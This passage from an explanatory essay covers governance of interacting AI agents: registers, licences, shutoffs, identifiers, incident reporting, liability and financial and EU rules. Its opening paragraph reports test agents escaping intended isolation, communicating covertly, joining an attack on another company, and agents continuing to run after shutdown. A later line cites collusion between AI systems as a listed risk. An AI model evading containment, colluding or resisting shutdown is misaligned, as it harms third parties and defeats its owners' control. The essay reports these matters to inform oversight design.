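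OpenAI owned all of the roughly 1,200 agents it was testing in July 2026 and had meant to keep them isolated. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on another company, Hugging Face. Owners can also have difficulty stopping agents, because when they shut one down, any others it launched may keep running unless the shutdown signal reaches them or they have a time limit.

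On a shared platform, a mistake can bind two companies before either notices it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a multi-day negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A platform could prevent this by making agents confirm their authority just before a deal, or by allowing a cooling-off period.

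No such platform exists in an open environment, so the operators of separate marketplaces, identity services and tool directories would have to cooperate to stop a failure there. Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has brought these operators together, and that it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's agents in an emergency.

### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

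Chiodo and Müller propose a register so that developers can find out what other systems are operating. An entry would describe a system, its owner, where it operates and how it behaves. They accept that registering every system is infeasible, so the duty to register would apply only above some threshold of scale, impact or risk. Small companies could use the register without having to join it.

They argue that even a partial register would help. If it listed 10% of all systems, interactions between "invisible" systems would fall by 19%, because 0.9² = 0.81. If it listed 70%, they would fall by 91%. But these figures count an interaction as visible even if only one of the two systems is registered, and predicting the endless dinner required knowing both customs. If both systems must be registered, a 10% register covers only 1% of pairs, and a 70% register covers 49%.

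A threshold based on size could also miss dangerous populations of small systems. No single rooftop solar panel in Germany mattered to the grid, and no single clinic buys enough gloves to attract a regulator's attention. A useful register would have to count how many small systems follow the same rule.

Chiodo and Müller also propose licences for companies, their directors or individual developers. Applicants might have to pass a test on safe deployment, and could lose the licence if their system did harm. Licensing might well have discouraged the careless update at Knight Capital. It would help the clinics less, because a competent developer could still not know that 199 other agents had the same rule. Also, many people who now deploy agents are not developers.

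Their third proposal is a duty to monitor systems and shut them off automatically when they suddenly become much faster, larger or more erratic. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades per minute could have saved Knight, which by their figures was trading about $29 million a minute when it failed. But Knight handled roughly a tenth of US share trading, so it would probably have exceeded this limit on any normal day. Each system would need a limit based on its own normal activity.

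They add that only one party to a harmful interaction needs a working shutoff. This is true of the two booksellers and of the server that fails with four agents but not with three. It is not true of the clinics, because if one agent had been shut off, the other 199 would still have caused the shortage.

### Identifiers that lead to an owner

A limit on each clinic's orders works only if the marketplace knows which agents belong to which clinic. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a person or organisation. Törnberg likewise argues that whoever operates an agent has to be accountable for it, because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured.

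The cryptography for agent identifiers already exists, but no widely trusted body issues them. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents but has little reason to issue them to others, and people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious place to get them. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to issue them.

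Cancelling an identifier is also hard, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. Issuers usually deal with this by making identifiers expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

### Reporting incidents

Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have already made the news. Companies find subtler failures internally but, according to Reid and colleagues, often keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. The researchers propose that members of a shared platform agree to report incidents to one another. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

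But a clinic whose agent ordered 200 boxes would not think it had an incident to report. The marketplace would have to report the shortage, and investigators would then need records from many clinics. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign its own agents' records so that investigators can link them later. A signature shows that the company vouched for a record, but the record could still be false.

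### Who pays when nobody was at fault?

Suppose the glove shortage forces the clinics to cancel operations worth €1 million. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. If any one agent had kept ordering 100 boxes, the others would still have used up the stock by the second week, so by this test no clinic caused the loss. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and say that such harm can be attributed only to the group, but they leave the legal consequences to lawyers.

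A court could divide the loss equally, at €5,000 per clinic. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a partial precedent. California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. But those manufacturers had all sold a harmful drug, whereas each clinic placed a reasonable order. Equal shares would also give a clinic little reason to improve its agent, since it would pay the same whatever the agent did.

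The law could instead make the marketplace's operator pay, because the operator could see the total and impose a limit. This would give the operator a strong reason to watch for shortages, but also to exclude unfamiliar agents. Third, the members could agree in advance to a common fund. If each clinic paid €100 a year, the fund could cover one such loss every 50 years without anyone having to prove fault. The fund would not prevent the loss, and it would be hard to set up among strangers in an open environment.

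### Secrecy, evasion and power

Companies would object to a register that revealed their trade secrets. Chiodo and Müller reply that even a little information can be very useful, and that simply knowing which cars drive themselves would help. Publishing too much could also do harm. Sellers that could read one another's pricing rules could keep prices high more easily. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger automatic limits, so that agents can't exploit them. A sensible register would therefore publish each system's owner and purpose, and give the details only to a regulator.

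Anyone planning to cause trouble could choose not to register their agents. A marketplace can turn away unregistered agents, but no one controls access to the open internet, and an agent can often pass as a human customer.

Keeping the register current would take a lot of work. If it covered a million agents and their owners updated each one monthly, it would receive about 33,000 changes a day. Officials could examine only a small fraction of these. But companies may already hold some of the information. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a guide for financial institutions by the law firm Skadden, advises them to keep a central inventory of their AI systems.

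Whoever runs the register or the emergency stop would also gain power over everyone else. A marketplace that sells its own products could use either to hurt its rivals. Törnberg recommends that authorities record their decisions and reasons and allow independent appeals, but notes that appeals can repeat the original bias. An emergency stop has to take effect before an appeal can be heard, so the operator's power to suspend an agent should probably lapse after a short time unless somebody independent renews it.

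### What financial rules already do

Financial regulators already use several of these ideas. Six months after the Flash Crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million in 2013. But the rule covers one broker's orders at a time, so many brokers could each stay within their limits while their customers all sold at once.

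European law goes further. Firms must tell their regulator if they trade by algorithm, and the regulator can demand a description of their strategies and limits, so it has something like a confidential register. Rules known as RTS 6 require each firm to test its algorithms before use and to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader or client, responsible for each order. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the past six months.

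RTS 6 also requires firms to ensure that their algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets. A firm can check how its own algorithm reacts to a falling market, but this won't show how many others will react the same way. Companion rules require trading venues to be able to slow or stop trading. Together, the duties on firms and venues come closest to what federated governance needs, and they work because the participants are identifiable and have to trade through a venue. These rules impose no comparable duties on the glove marketplace.

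In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers financial institutions a "menu" of 12 practices and is explicitly not an international standard. In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB asks institutions to define when an agent needs human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The FSB now warns that agents don't reason like humans, and that new tools or prompts can change what they do. It thus recognises that a model can behave differently without retraining.

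Almost all of this advice concerns one institution's own systems. The draft asks institutions to consider the risk of concentration among their suppliers, but a bank usually can't tell how many other banks rely on the same model. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, a blog post by elmerdata, makes the same point about correlated judgement, which depends on what everyone else bought. The post also describes an October 2025 FSB report that suggested ways for authorities to measure this concentration and found that the authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage.

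### Rules written for AI

The EU AI Act covers systems that work out their outputs from the inputs they receive. These systems "may" adapt after deployment but do not have to, so a language model with frozen weights can count. But a recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The booksellers' programs and the German inverters would therefore fall outside the Act, although they are among the clearest examples of collective failure.

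The Act's main duties fall on the company that provides a system and the company that uses it. For systems it classes as high-risk, it also sets up an EU database and requires providers to report serious incidents. These resemble a register and an incident-reporting scheme, but they cover individual systems, not how they affect one another. The high-risk category depends largely on what a system is for, so an agent that buys gloves would probably not qualify.

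A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it lists a tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. This addresses interaction, but only from the developer's side. A developer can test copies of its own model together, but it can't easily test the agents that its customers will build and connect to other companies' agents.

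Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary, and Reid and colleagues list it among guides for organisations that run their own agents. They draw on it for a few measures that span organisations, such as mapping which data passes between them. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards, which includes work on identity and on helping agents from different developers work together. Common standards would make identifiers much more practical, but wouldn't oblige anyone to use them.

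The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and it concerns each company's own controls.

Some officials have started to ask about failures that involve many firms at once. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about the risks of the most advanced AI and, as quoted by elmerdata, asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". The letter is mainly about cyberattacks and has no legal force. In June 2026, eight members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about investors who let AI agents trade for them, including who is responsible when an agent trades badly and what happens when similarly trained agents all make the same trade at once. They wanted answers by 31 July, but elmerdata had found no public reply about five weeks after that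 date.
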